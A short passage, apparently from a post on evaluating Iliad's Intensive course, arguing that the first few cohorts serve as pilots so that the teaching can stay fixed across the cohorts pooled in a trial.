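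Urgency also makes it harder to keep the teaching the same from one cohort to the next. Iliad says that almost no module of its first Intensive existed more than two days before it was taught. A trial can't pool cohorts if the course changes completely each month, so the first two or three should be pilots. Teachers could use them to find out which theorems are too hard and whether the definition task works, then keep the unit fixed for the cohorts included in the trial.
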